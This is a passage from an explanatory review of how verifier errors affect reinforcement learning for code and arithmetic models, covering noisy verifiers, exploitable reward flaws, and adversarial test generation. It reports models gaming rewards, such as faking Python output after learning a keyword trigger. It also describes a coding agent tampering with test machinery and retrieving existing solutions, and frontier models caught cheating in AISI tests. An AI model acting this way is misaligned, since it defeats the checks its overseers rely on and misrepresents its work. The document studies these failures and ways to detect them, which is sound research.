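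The collapse also happened faster than the formula allows. At $J = -0.1$, accuracy should change at no more than about a tenth of the speed it does with a perfect verifier. Yet it fell by 12.6 points, while the perfect verifier raised it by only 8.0 in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a possible cause, that a failing model may write longer answers. The training software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, whether or not it was on the right track, so longer answers would have pushed $J$ further below zero.

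The two settings with $J = 0.3$ show that the kind of error also matters. Rejecting 70% of correct answers did less harm than accepting 70% of wrong ones. The formula gives the same order for a model that is usually wrong, because when the verifier accepts only a few answers, all of them correct, $\sigma$ is small and each accepted answer has a large effect. The order reverses late in training, when nearly all answers are correct. Rejecting correct answers then does lasting harm, because the unjustified rejections far outnumber the justified ones.

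### A worked example

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues discussed earlier, one verifier caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. We again assume that it accepts 95% of correct answers from both generators and that each generator is wrong half the time, so $p = 0.5$.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| FPR | 0.32 | 0.83 |
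| $J$ | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Share of answers accepted, $q$ | 0.635 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 0.481 | 0.313 |
| $J/\sigma$ | 1.31 | 0.38 |

The strong generator learns about 3.4 times more slowly ($1.31/0.38$), but still in the right direction. $J$ falls by a factor of more than five, but GRPO offsets part of that drop because it divides by a smaller standard deviation, which magnifies the few remaining rejections. Error detection would have to fall to 5% before $J$ reached zero.

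These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the verifier would accept all eight of the strong generator's answers 39% of the time, against 3% for the weak generator, and such groups provide no signal. Accounting for these groups, the slowdown is about 4.3 times. That is large, but a laboratory with enough computing power could make up for it by training longer.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

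Longer training helps only if the verifier's errors stay random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on what the answer contains. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by using a word that makes the verifier more likely to accept its answer, but random errors have no such pattern to learn.

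The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so they could add one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier and track true accuracy throughout. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each problem. The table shows accuracy on another 500 problems.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
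|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
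| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues, like Rad and colleagues, describe the effect of random errors as a delay. Most of the results fit that description, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end of the runs.

Systematic rejections of correct answers also did little lasting harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic.

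Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, meaning nearly every remaining wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so training no longer favored correct ones and accuracy stopped rising.

In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, either above or below. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, so it would have seemed the better verifier before training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

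The keyword flaws show the same problem more clearly. With "Certainly", the models opened their answers with the word and mostly continued to reason correctly. With "python", they began to write what looked like Python code and then made up its output. They couldn't run code, so the results were almost always wrong. Few answers contained the keyword at the start of training, so the initial FPR was low and did not predict the collapse.

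To find out why some keywords are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues ran 51 more experiments with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. They calculated the second measure, called the conditional advantage, by averaging the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given each answer containing the phrase. A negative value means the phrase tends to appear in bad answers.

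Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat its instructions, which contained the phrase, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It disappeared during training, and the model reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy levelled off at around 70% in the two examples Egashira and colleagues describe.

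Some flaws are also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the flaw only delayed training, presumably because a model can't easily control how long its answers are. A less reliable trigger also did less damage. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped using the trick.

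Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped. Using it for one step in ten was enough to get most plateaued runs improving again, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for one step in two. The models usually kept the trick and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so from then on the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

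The experiments used simple sums and planted flaws, but model size doesn't seem to explain the results. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same three patterns of delay, plateau and collapse.

### Test suites with natural holes

Gaps in real test suites are also systematic errors. Zhang tested how these gaps affect training, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

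Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks in two ways, with five runs of 400 steps each. The only difference was whether the original tests or the extra tests decided the reward. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 tasks the models had not trained on.

The models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong, passing the original tests but failing the extra ones, also stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models showed no growth in this share either, even in runs of 800 steps, though the results for one of them could not rule out a moderate rise.

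The false-positive rate varied widely between tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks where at least one did, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Tasks ranked similarly before and during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

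Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be incorrect. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as a faulty test, an input that the task did not allow, or a time limit.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update made only wrong programs more likely. Zhang found no sign that the models learned to exploit the leaky tests. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the false positives for the task with the most persistent hole were 55 different programs rather than one repeated trick. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the models already made, and that the models didn't learn new ones from them.

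However, the study had limited power to detect harm. Training raised accuracy on new MBPP tasks by only 2 to 3 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for false positives to reduce. The reported counts also imply that each 400-step run trained on a given task only about three times.

A second verifier could catch some of what a test suite misses. Zhang asked strong language models to tell false positives from correct programs by reading the code without running it. On the small trained models' programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the correct program above the false positive about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On its own programs, the figure was only 62%. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, was about as weak on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty seems to come more from the programs themselves than from a model judging its own work. Zhou and colleagues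 found in mathematics that stronger generators make errors that are harder to see, and Zhang's result extends that pattern to code, though it compares only two models on one benchmark.

### Why the three studies disagree

Rad and colleagues found that a noisy verifier only slows learning, Egashira and colleagues found that it can destroy a model's ability, and Zhang found almost no effect. The results differ because the models could learn different things about the verifier's mistakes.

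An invented example shows how a high $J$ can mislead. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and the verifier accepts all of them. Another 45% contain ordinary errors, and the verifier accepts 5% of these. The last 5% use a trick that always gets a wrong answer accepted. The verifier therefore accepts 14.5% of wrong answers, so $J$ is 0.855. Training then removes the ordinary errors, because the verifier usually rejects them. Eventually every remaining wrong answer uses the trick, the FPR is 1, and $J$ is 0. Training stalls, much as it did with the near misses. If the verifier accepted only 95% of correct answers, $J$ would end at −0.05 and answers using the trick would slowly replace correct ones.

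Rad and colleagues' formula can describe this, because it gives the direction of learning at each moment and allows $J$ to change over time. Their experiment kept the error rates fixed, so it couldn't show the effect.

The "python" collapse is harder to explain with this formula. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so $J$ could never fall below 0, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The formula treats each problem separately and assumes that training can shift probability directly from wrong answers to correct ones, whereas a real model learns habits that carry over from one problem to the next. At the start, attempting a sum without the keyword succeeded about one time in five, while an answer with the keyword always earned the reward. Training therefore favoured answers with the keyword, and the habits the model learned along with them ruined its arithmetic.

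This also suggests why Zhang saw so little harm. A keyword works on every problem, so each of the 32,000 problems in a run could reinforce the same habit. A gap in one MBPP test suite allows a particular mistake on one task, and exploiting it teaches the model little that helps on the next. The wrong program also earns the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour it when the model can produce both. However, Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, and a stronger model might find a weakness that many test suites share.

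A verifier's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will go. It matters more whether the verifier reliably accepts some wrong answer, whether the model already sometimes produces it, and whether the same approach gets wrong answers accepted on many problems.

### A coding agent that found shortcuts

Coding agents have more ways to find such an approach, because they can search files and run commands. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective for these agents.

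The team judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether the verifier takes few enough resources to score the huge number of answers that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of what the user wants it measures. Robustness is whether its judgments hold up on unusual answers and against a model being trained to satisfy it. The team holds that most verifiers meet only two of the three. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust but measure only a small part of what the user wants, while language-model judges are scalable and cover more but are easier to exploit. Roughly, faithfulness determines how high $J$ is at the start of training, and robustness determines whether it stays there.

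The team's best evidence comes from training Qwen-Turbo to repair software, with rewards based on test results. Although the team had already removed known leaks from the training environments, the model still found two broad kinds of shortcut. It exploited weaknesses in the environment, such as access to the tests, and it searched for existing solutions.

Only some of these shortcuts had a higher pass rate. Attempts that interfered with the test machinery passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, while attempts in which the agent retrieved existing solution material passed 72.3% of the time. This does not prove that retrieval caused the success, since the agent may have used it on different tasks. But training reinforces whatever passes more often than average, so it can reinforce this behaviour even though only 4.3% of attempts contained it.

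The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions and reduces the reward when it detects a shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list, so the verifier changed along with the agent. The table shows the average over three software repair benchmarks.

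| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a recognised shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The totals in the last row are the sums of the two rows above. The monitored agent's test pass rate is almost 8 points lower, but it solved far more tasks without a recognised shortcut, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the wrong model.

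The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor used in training was also used to classify solutions as clean. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, the table counts solutions that use it as clean. A review by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would be a better test.

### Does a stronger generator exploit more?

The Qwen Team's claim is about growing capability, but few of its experiments vary the generator's capability. The shortcut experiment comes closest, because it follows one model through training. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in the run. The model's greater skill by then could explain the fall, but so could its longer adaptation to the same tests. Egashira and colleagues' "python" collapse shows that adaptation alone can cause such a fall, since those models became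 worse at the task as they exploited the verifier more.

In other experiments, *The Verification Horizon* varies the verifier, comparing judges that look at a web page's code and screenshots with one that operates the page in a browser. Models trained with the static judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores, while output length stayed stable with the interactive judge. This shows that one verifier can be more robust than another, but not how well either would judge a stronger generator's output.

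Four language models served as judges of large programs written from scratch. Measured against the original projects' test suites, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best of up to four candidate programs 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. The main results pool programs from generators of varying strength, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.5. A breakdown by generator would show whether judges do worse on programs from stronger models. The experiments with user feedback don't address this question either, because they compare training methods.

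The team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a perfect verifier for all programs. But the theorem holds however strong the generator is, so it does not by itself imply that a given verifier gets worse as generators improve.

A direct test would train models of different strengths against the same fixed verifier and compare how quickly each began to exploit it. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that a fixed test suite can stop being a good guide when a capable agent trains against it for long enough. This did not happen with Zhang's small models within 800 steps.

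A more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts but less inclined to use them. To measure how often models cheat, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read the full record of each run in its tests and flag actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task's permitted scope. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often.

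## Training a test writer against a code writer

A test suite that never changes becomes less useful as the generator learns to pass it. This Python function should return the largest number in a list, but it has a bug:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function starts its running maximum, `best`, at 0. It correctly returns the largest number in any list of positive numbers, such as 9 for [4, 9, 2], but for [−3, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1.

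Suppose a generator writes eight programs for this task, six correct and two with this bug, and the test suite contains only positive numbers. All eight pass, so the group gives GRPO no training signal and the bug persists. Earlier in training, the same suite was useful because it rejected programs that crashed or returned the first number in the list. As the generator stops making those mistakes, a growing share of its remaining bugs are ones the suite can't detect.

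Adding the test [−3, −1] → −1 restores the training signal. Six programs now get a reward of 1 and two get 0, so each correct program has an advantage of +0.58 and each buggy one has −1.73.

The expected output has to be right, though. A test with an expected output of −3 for [−3, −1] is invalid and rejects all six correct programs. It would also accept a program with a different bug, such as picking the number with the largest absolute value. For this group, an expected output of 0 would be even worse. That test accepts both buggy programs and rejects every correct one, so Youden's J is −1 and training spreads the bug.

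Weak test suites are common. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, are wrong. People could write better tests, but the generator's bugs change as it learns. A second model can read the generator's current programs and write tests to expose their bugs, as long as something checks the tests' expected outputs.

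### How Code-A1 works

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model against each other. One copy is the generator and the other writes tests. For each programming problem, a training step runs as follows:

1. The generator writes eight programs.
2. The test writer reads the problem and one of the programs, and writes eight sets of five tests for it. It does the same for the other seven programs. The prompt always describes the program as buggy, whether or not it is.
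3. A reference solution, meaning a program already known to solve the problem, runs every test input. A test is valid if the input causes no error, the test doesn't repeat another one in its set, and the expected output matches the reference solution's output. If only the expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the right one and keeps the test. It discards other invalid tests.
4. Each program runs on the tests written for it. It also runs on tests that earlier programs failed on the same problem, which the system keeps in a store called the Mistake Book.
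5. GRPO updates both models, and the system updates the store.

Write $P_{\text{new}}$ for the share of new tests that a program passes and $P_{\text{old}}$ for the share of stored tests that it passes. The generator's reward is

$$R_{\text{code}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}),$$

with $P_{\text{new}}$ averaged over the eight test sets. If the store has no tests for the problem, the reward is just $P_{\text{new}}$.

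The test writer earns reward for validity and for difficulty:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)A.$$

$V$ is the share of a set's tests that were valid before any correction. $A$ measures how well the set exposes the program's bugs. If the store is empty, $A = 1 - P_{\text{new}}$; otherwise, $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})$. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$.

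Suppose the store is empty and the test writer reads the buggy `largest` function. It writes [4, 9, 2] → 9, [7] → 7, [0, −2] → 0, [−5] → −5 and [−3, −1] → −3. The last expected output is wrong, so $V = 0.8$. The system corrects it to −1. The function then passes three of the five tests, so $A = 0.4$ and the reward is 0.6. Other sets would earn the following:

| Five tests for the buggy function | $V$ | $A$ | Reward |
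|---|---|---|---|
| Positive lists, correct outputs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| The mixed set above | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Negative lists, wrong outputs | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Negative lists, correct outputs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test writer earns the same reward for an easy test as for a hard test with the wrong expected answer. To earn more, it has to find the bug and work out what a correct program would return.

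The system then adds the two failed tests, [−5] → −5 and [−3, −1] → −1, to the store. If a later program starts its maximum at 0 again, it fails both and earns only 0.5, even when all the new tests use positive numbers. Each stored test has a failure count that rises with every further failure and falls with every pass. The system removes the test when its count reaches zero.

As the formula is written, $P_{\text{old}}$ can't make the test writer's reward favour new tests that are harder than the stored ones, which is why Wang and colleagues included it. GRPO compares the eight test sets for one program with each other, and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the same for all eight, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts their average reward. The second formula's only remaining effect is to halve the weight of difficulty relative to validity once a problem has stored tests.

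### Why Code-A1 uses two models

If a single model wrote both the code and the tests, it would earn reward for passing its own tests. If it could also see the code while writing tests, it could write an easy one for the buggy function, such as [7] → 7, and the generator's reward for passing would offset the penalty for an easy test. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion. The usual protection is to hide the code from the model while it writes tests, but then it can't see a line such as `best = 0`. With two separate models, the test writer gets no reward when the generator's code passes, so it can safely read the code.

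The experiments show how much access to the code matters, but not how serious collusion would be, because the single-model version that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison never had that access. The table gives average accuracy on three Python benchmarks after 111 training steps on 9,688 problems.

| Model size | Before training | Dataset's fixed tests | One model, code hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
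| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led the next-best method by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. The dataset, KodCode, is synthetic. Wang and colleagues describe its fixed tests as human-annotated, but Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *EvolveCoder* that GPT-4o wrote its solutions and tests. Code-A1 may therefore have beaten tests written by another model rather than by people, which would make its small lead less impressive.

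Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using the smallest model. The test score in the next table is the accuracy of the tests multiplied by their mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged programs they detect.

| Version | Code accuracy | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95% | 7.14 |
| Test writer supplies inputs only | 56.59% | 2.43 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78% | 6.99 |
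| Test writer can't see the code | 55.00% | 5.59 |

Removing either the code or the store made the generator less accurate than the one trained on the dataset's fixed tests. When the reference solution supplied every expected output, the generator did only slightly worse, but the test writer became much worse at writing complete tests. With no reward for validity, the test score fell to 3.94, and with no reward for difficulty, the test writer ended up writing trivial tests.

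One training problem gives a list of numbers and a target, and asks for every distinct set of three numbers from the list that adds up to the target. The generator's program passed the dataset's tests but could list the same three numbers twice. The untrained test writer's tests didn't expose this bug. After training, it wrote lists with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, for which the program returns −2, 1, 1 more than once.

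The tests may not need to keep changing. Wang and colleagues took tests from the trained test writer, which had learned from an improving generator, and used them as a fixed suite to train a new 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The new generator reached 56.75% accuracy, keeping most of Code-A1's advantage over the dataset's tests.

In sets of five, Code-A1's tests were more accurate than the single-model version's at every model size, but the single model's tests detected more of the damaged programs. Even the largest Code-A1 test writer was only 37% accurate, so without a reference solution to correct the expected outputs, many of its tests would penalize correct code.

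UTRL, an earlier method, also trains two models against each other. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) notes that UTRL also needs reference programs during training.

### Choosing bugs that the tests miss

Code-A1's generator is trained to write correct programs, and the test writer learns from the remaining mistakes. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead selects wrong programs that pass the test writer's tests and trains the test writer on them, so they serve as adversarial examples against the verifier.

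The test writer reads a problem and a buggy program, then writes one test. It earns equally weighted rewards for giving the correct expected output, exposing the bug and following the required format. It can earn the reward for exposing the bug only if the expected output is correct.

The system then looks for a harder bug. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't trained here, writes new programs from the problem description. The system keeps one that passes the test just written but fails a full suite of human-written tests. Suppose the test was [−3, −1] → −1. A program that starts its maximum at 0 fails this test, while one that starts at −1,000 passes it but is still wrong for [−5,000, −2,000]. Training on the second program pushes the test writer towards more extreme lists.

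Li and colleagues sampled ordinary attempts instead of asking GPT-4o-mini to plant a bug that the test would miss. Planting bugs takes less computing power, but planted bugs might not resemble real ones. In the version they call adaptive, the search starts only if the test writer has already exposed the current bug, because a bug it hasn't exposed is still hard enough to be worth keeping.

The table shows results on 911 pairs of problems and buggy programs.

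| Test writer | Expected output correct | Output correct and bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on adaptive bugs | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs. The share of bugs exposed rose another 3 points overall when the bugs were replaced as the test writer improved. On the hardest third of the pairs, it rose slightly less, from 18.4% to 21.1%.

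The system also had difficulty finding replacements. With up to 10 attempts per case, it found a suitable program in 17.1% of cases. Raising the limit to 20 increased this to 23.0%, but 30 attempts reached only 23.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that bugs that evade the tests become rarer as the test writer improves, so the training signal from them can weaken.

Experiments by Li and colleagues also show why valid, difficult tests are hard to write. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are harder to predict. When they rewarded the test writer for finding such inputs even if it got the output wrong, 62.6% of its inputs exposed the bug once a reference solution supplied the output. But the test writer's own output was correct only 44.7% of the time, and only 30.1% of its tests both had the correct output and exposed the bug. When they rewarded only tests that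 did both, more outputs were correct (67.7%) but fewer inputs exposed the bug (47.5%), and the share of tests that did both was almost the same, at 29.7%.

The first of these test writers would therefore expose about twice as many bugs if a reference solution filled in the expected outputs. Code-A1 has this advantage throughout training because it corrects wrong outputs and keeps the tests.

ATGen needs a reference solution and a reliable test suite only while training the test writer. Li and colleagues used the trained test writer to provide rewards for a 3-billion-parameter generator. That generator became more accurate than ones trained with tests from an untrained Qwen model or from UTGen, an earlier test writer that had learned by imitation. This suggests that a trained test writer could be useful on problems without reference solutions. However, the evaluation problems came from APPS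 and Codeforces, as did the test writer's training problems.

### Teaching validity before difficulty

A weak model may almost never write a test that is both valid and able to make the code fail. If the reward requires both, nearly every test scores zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they split the training into two stages (*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*).

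In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from the problem's examples. For the `largest` function, [7] → 7 earns 1. When about 75% of tests succeed, the second stage begins. A test must now also make a particular wrong program fail, so [7] → 7 earns nothing and [−3, −1] → −1 earns 1. A crash or a timeout also counts as a failure. The wrong programs come from a store that keeps only the generator's recent output, so the test writer practises on current mistakes.

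A single model writes both the code and the tests, and it sees the program while writing a test. Wang and colleagues warn against this arrangement. But here the reward for code comes only from the dataset's own tests, so the model gains nothing by making its generated tests easy.

Xu and colleagues also explain mathematically why tests need both properties. Suppose a system ranks programs by how many generated tests they pass. Each valid test that a wrong program fails gives a correct program a one-point advantage over it, but an invalid test can give the wrong program that advantage instead, for example if the test expects 0 for the input [−3, −1] and the wrong program returns 0.

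Let $d$ be the share of tests that are valid and expose the wrong program, and let $u$ be the share that are invalid. After $K$ tests, the correct program's expected lead is at least $K(d-u)$. With $N$ programs, at least one of them correct, the chance that a wrong one comes first is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(d-u)^2/2}.$$

Here $d$ refers to the wrong program that is hardest to expose, and the result holds only if $d$ is larger than $u$. For two programs, if $d$ is 0.2 larger than $u$, the limit is about 14% with 100 tests and 2% with 200. The first training stage is meant to lower $u$ and the second to raise $d$.

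The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is a strong assumption when one model writes them all. A model that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it again, so more tests would repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write code raised its first-try accuracy from 5.6% to 11.2% on TACO, a collection of programming problems, and from 14.4% to 18.5% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. Training it to write both code and tests raised its accuracy to 12.3% on TACO and 20.6% on LiveCodeBench. The generated tests weren't used to grade the code during training, so the extra improvement presumably came from skills that the two tasks share.

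The second stage doesn't seem to have contributed to that improvement. On TACO, the 7-billion-parameter model's first-try accuracy was 24.2% when Xu and colleagues used only the validity reward and 24.1% when they used both stages. The second stage did improve the tests. When the model used its own tests along with public ones to pick one of 16 programs, accuracy was 36.7% after validity training alone and 39.4% after both stages. Adversarial tests can't be expected to improve a generator much if its reward doesn't depend on them.

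### What harder tests do to training

He et al. use harder tests to compute the reward. GPT-4o first describes several flawed programs someone might write, then works out which inputs would make them fail, and finally writes code to produce such inputs. The pipeline doesn't adapt to a particular generator.

Some bugs appear only on inputs with a special structure. One problem gives a tree of points and asks for the sum of the distances from each point to the root. A program that traces each path separately is fast enough on random trees, where the paths are short, but runs out of time if the tree is one long chain. A language model would struggle to type out a valid chain of thousands of points, but it can easily write a program that generates one.

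To get the expected outputs, He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem. They accepted the outputs only if two of the solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The method therefore needs problems that people have already solved. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 such problems.

He and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the hardest problems, precision was 17.8% with TACO's tests and 55.9% with HardTests. In some other comparisons the advantage was around 40 percentage points. HardTests also accepted more of the correct programs on these problems, 95% against 90% for TACO's tests.

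Precision depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on the tests. Suppose a suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the generator's programs are correct, precision is 90%. If only 5% are correct, precision is 33% with the same tests. Comparing two suites on the same programs is fair, but the low precision on hard problems doesn't by itself show that bugs in those programs are harder to catch.

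The new tests had a smaller advantage for stronger generators. Average precision rose by 18 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 11 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and 5 points for GPT-4o. For human-written programs it fell by 2 points, although the new tests accepted many more of the correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to slow programs, which are easy to catch with large inputs. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by language models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

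Qwen3-4B was trained twice on about 5,000 problems, with only the test suite changed, to see how the tests affect training. The table shows results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | Correct on first try | Correct within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Training with the weaker tests made the model slightly worse on its first try, and training with the harder tests made it slightly better. The two trained models differ by 2.5 points, or fewer than three problems, which is weak evidence on its own. When each model gets ten tries, the difference is about eight problems, which is stronger evidence.

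Zhang found that a weak test suite made almost no difference on short exercises. A weak suite can do more harm on competition problems, and a generator that learns to write slow algorithms for one problem can go on to write them for others.

Harder tests had a clearer effect in *EvolveCoder*, where Ruan and colleagues strengthened the tests over several rounds. GPT-4.1-mini first made existing programming problems harder and wrote about 20 tests for each. Eight open models then each wrote eight programs per problem. After all 64 programs were run on the tests, a language model wrote new tests based on five of the programs, chosen in one of two ways. Some groups of five had two of the most successful programs and three that behaved very differently from each other, and the model looked for cases that the existing tests had missed. Other groups had five programs with nearly identical test results.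 At least one of the five programs had to fail each new test, and at least one had to pass it.

The average pass rate on the same problems fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over four rounds, counting the initial tests as the first round. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate doesn't prove that the tests are better. Adding [−3, −1] → −1 to the tests for `largest` lowers the pass rate by rejecting buggy programs, but adding the incorrect test [−3, −1] → −3 also lowers it, because correct programs fail that test.

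Ruan and colleagues got better evidence by training Qwen3-4B separately on the tests from each round and averaging its scores on four coding benchmarks.

| Tests used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8 |
| First round | 46.6 |
| Second round | 47.2 |
| Third round | 48.5 |
| Fourth round | 49.0 |

Training on the initial tests added 1.8 points, and the later rounds added 2.4, for a total gain of 4.2. The steady rise suggests that most of the added tests were valid. However, some of the improvement may have come from the quantity of data rather than from targeting, since by the fourth round each problem had more than three times as many tests as at the start, and the dataset had 15% more problems.

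### Training without a reference solution

Ruan and colleagues discarded any new test that fewer than 10% of the 64 programs passed, assuming it was probably wrong. They did not check the tests against a reference solution. If most programs for `largest` handle negative numbers correctly, the filter removes a wrong test that expects −3 for [−3, −1], because almost none of the programs would return −3. But if 58 of the 64 programs start their maximum at 0, only six pass the valid test expecting −1. The filter then discards that test and can keep an invalid one expecting 0.

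The rule therefore removes some of the most valuable tests along with the mistaken ones. It also limits the tests to what the sampled models can already do, since at least seven of the 64 programs have to pass. The method doesn't require a solved problem to validate its tests, but Ruan and colleagues say they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) relied on agreement within a single model. Their method, Sol-Ver, used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 103,280 programming problems, then write programs and tests for them. To choose each test's expected output, the model worked through the problem several times and took the most common answer. If at least one program passed all the tests for a problem, Lin and colleagues assumed that the program and the tests were correct. About 45% of the examples met this condition in the first round.

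The model was then trained on the matching programs and tests. A second step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The rejected answer was a program that failed the accepted tests or, for test writing, a different expected output for the same input. The improved model wrote new programs and tests for the next round.

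Agreement between a program and a test is weaker evidence of correctness than a match with a reference solution. The same mistake, starting a maximum at 0, can lead the model to write both the buggy `largest` function and a test that expects 0 for [−3, −1]. The two agree, so both enter the training data as correct. A program that returns the right answer, −1, fails the test and becomes the rejected answer. Liang and colleagues warn that agreement can preserve this kind of shared misunderstanding.

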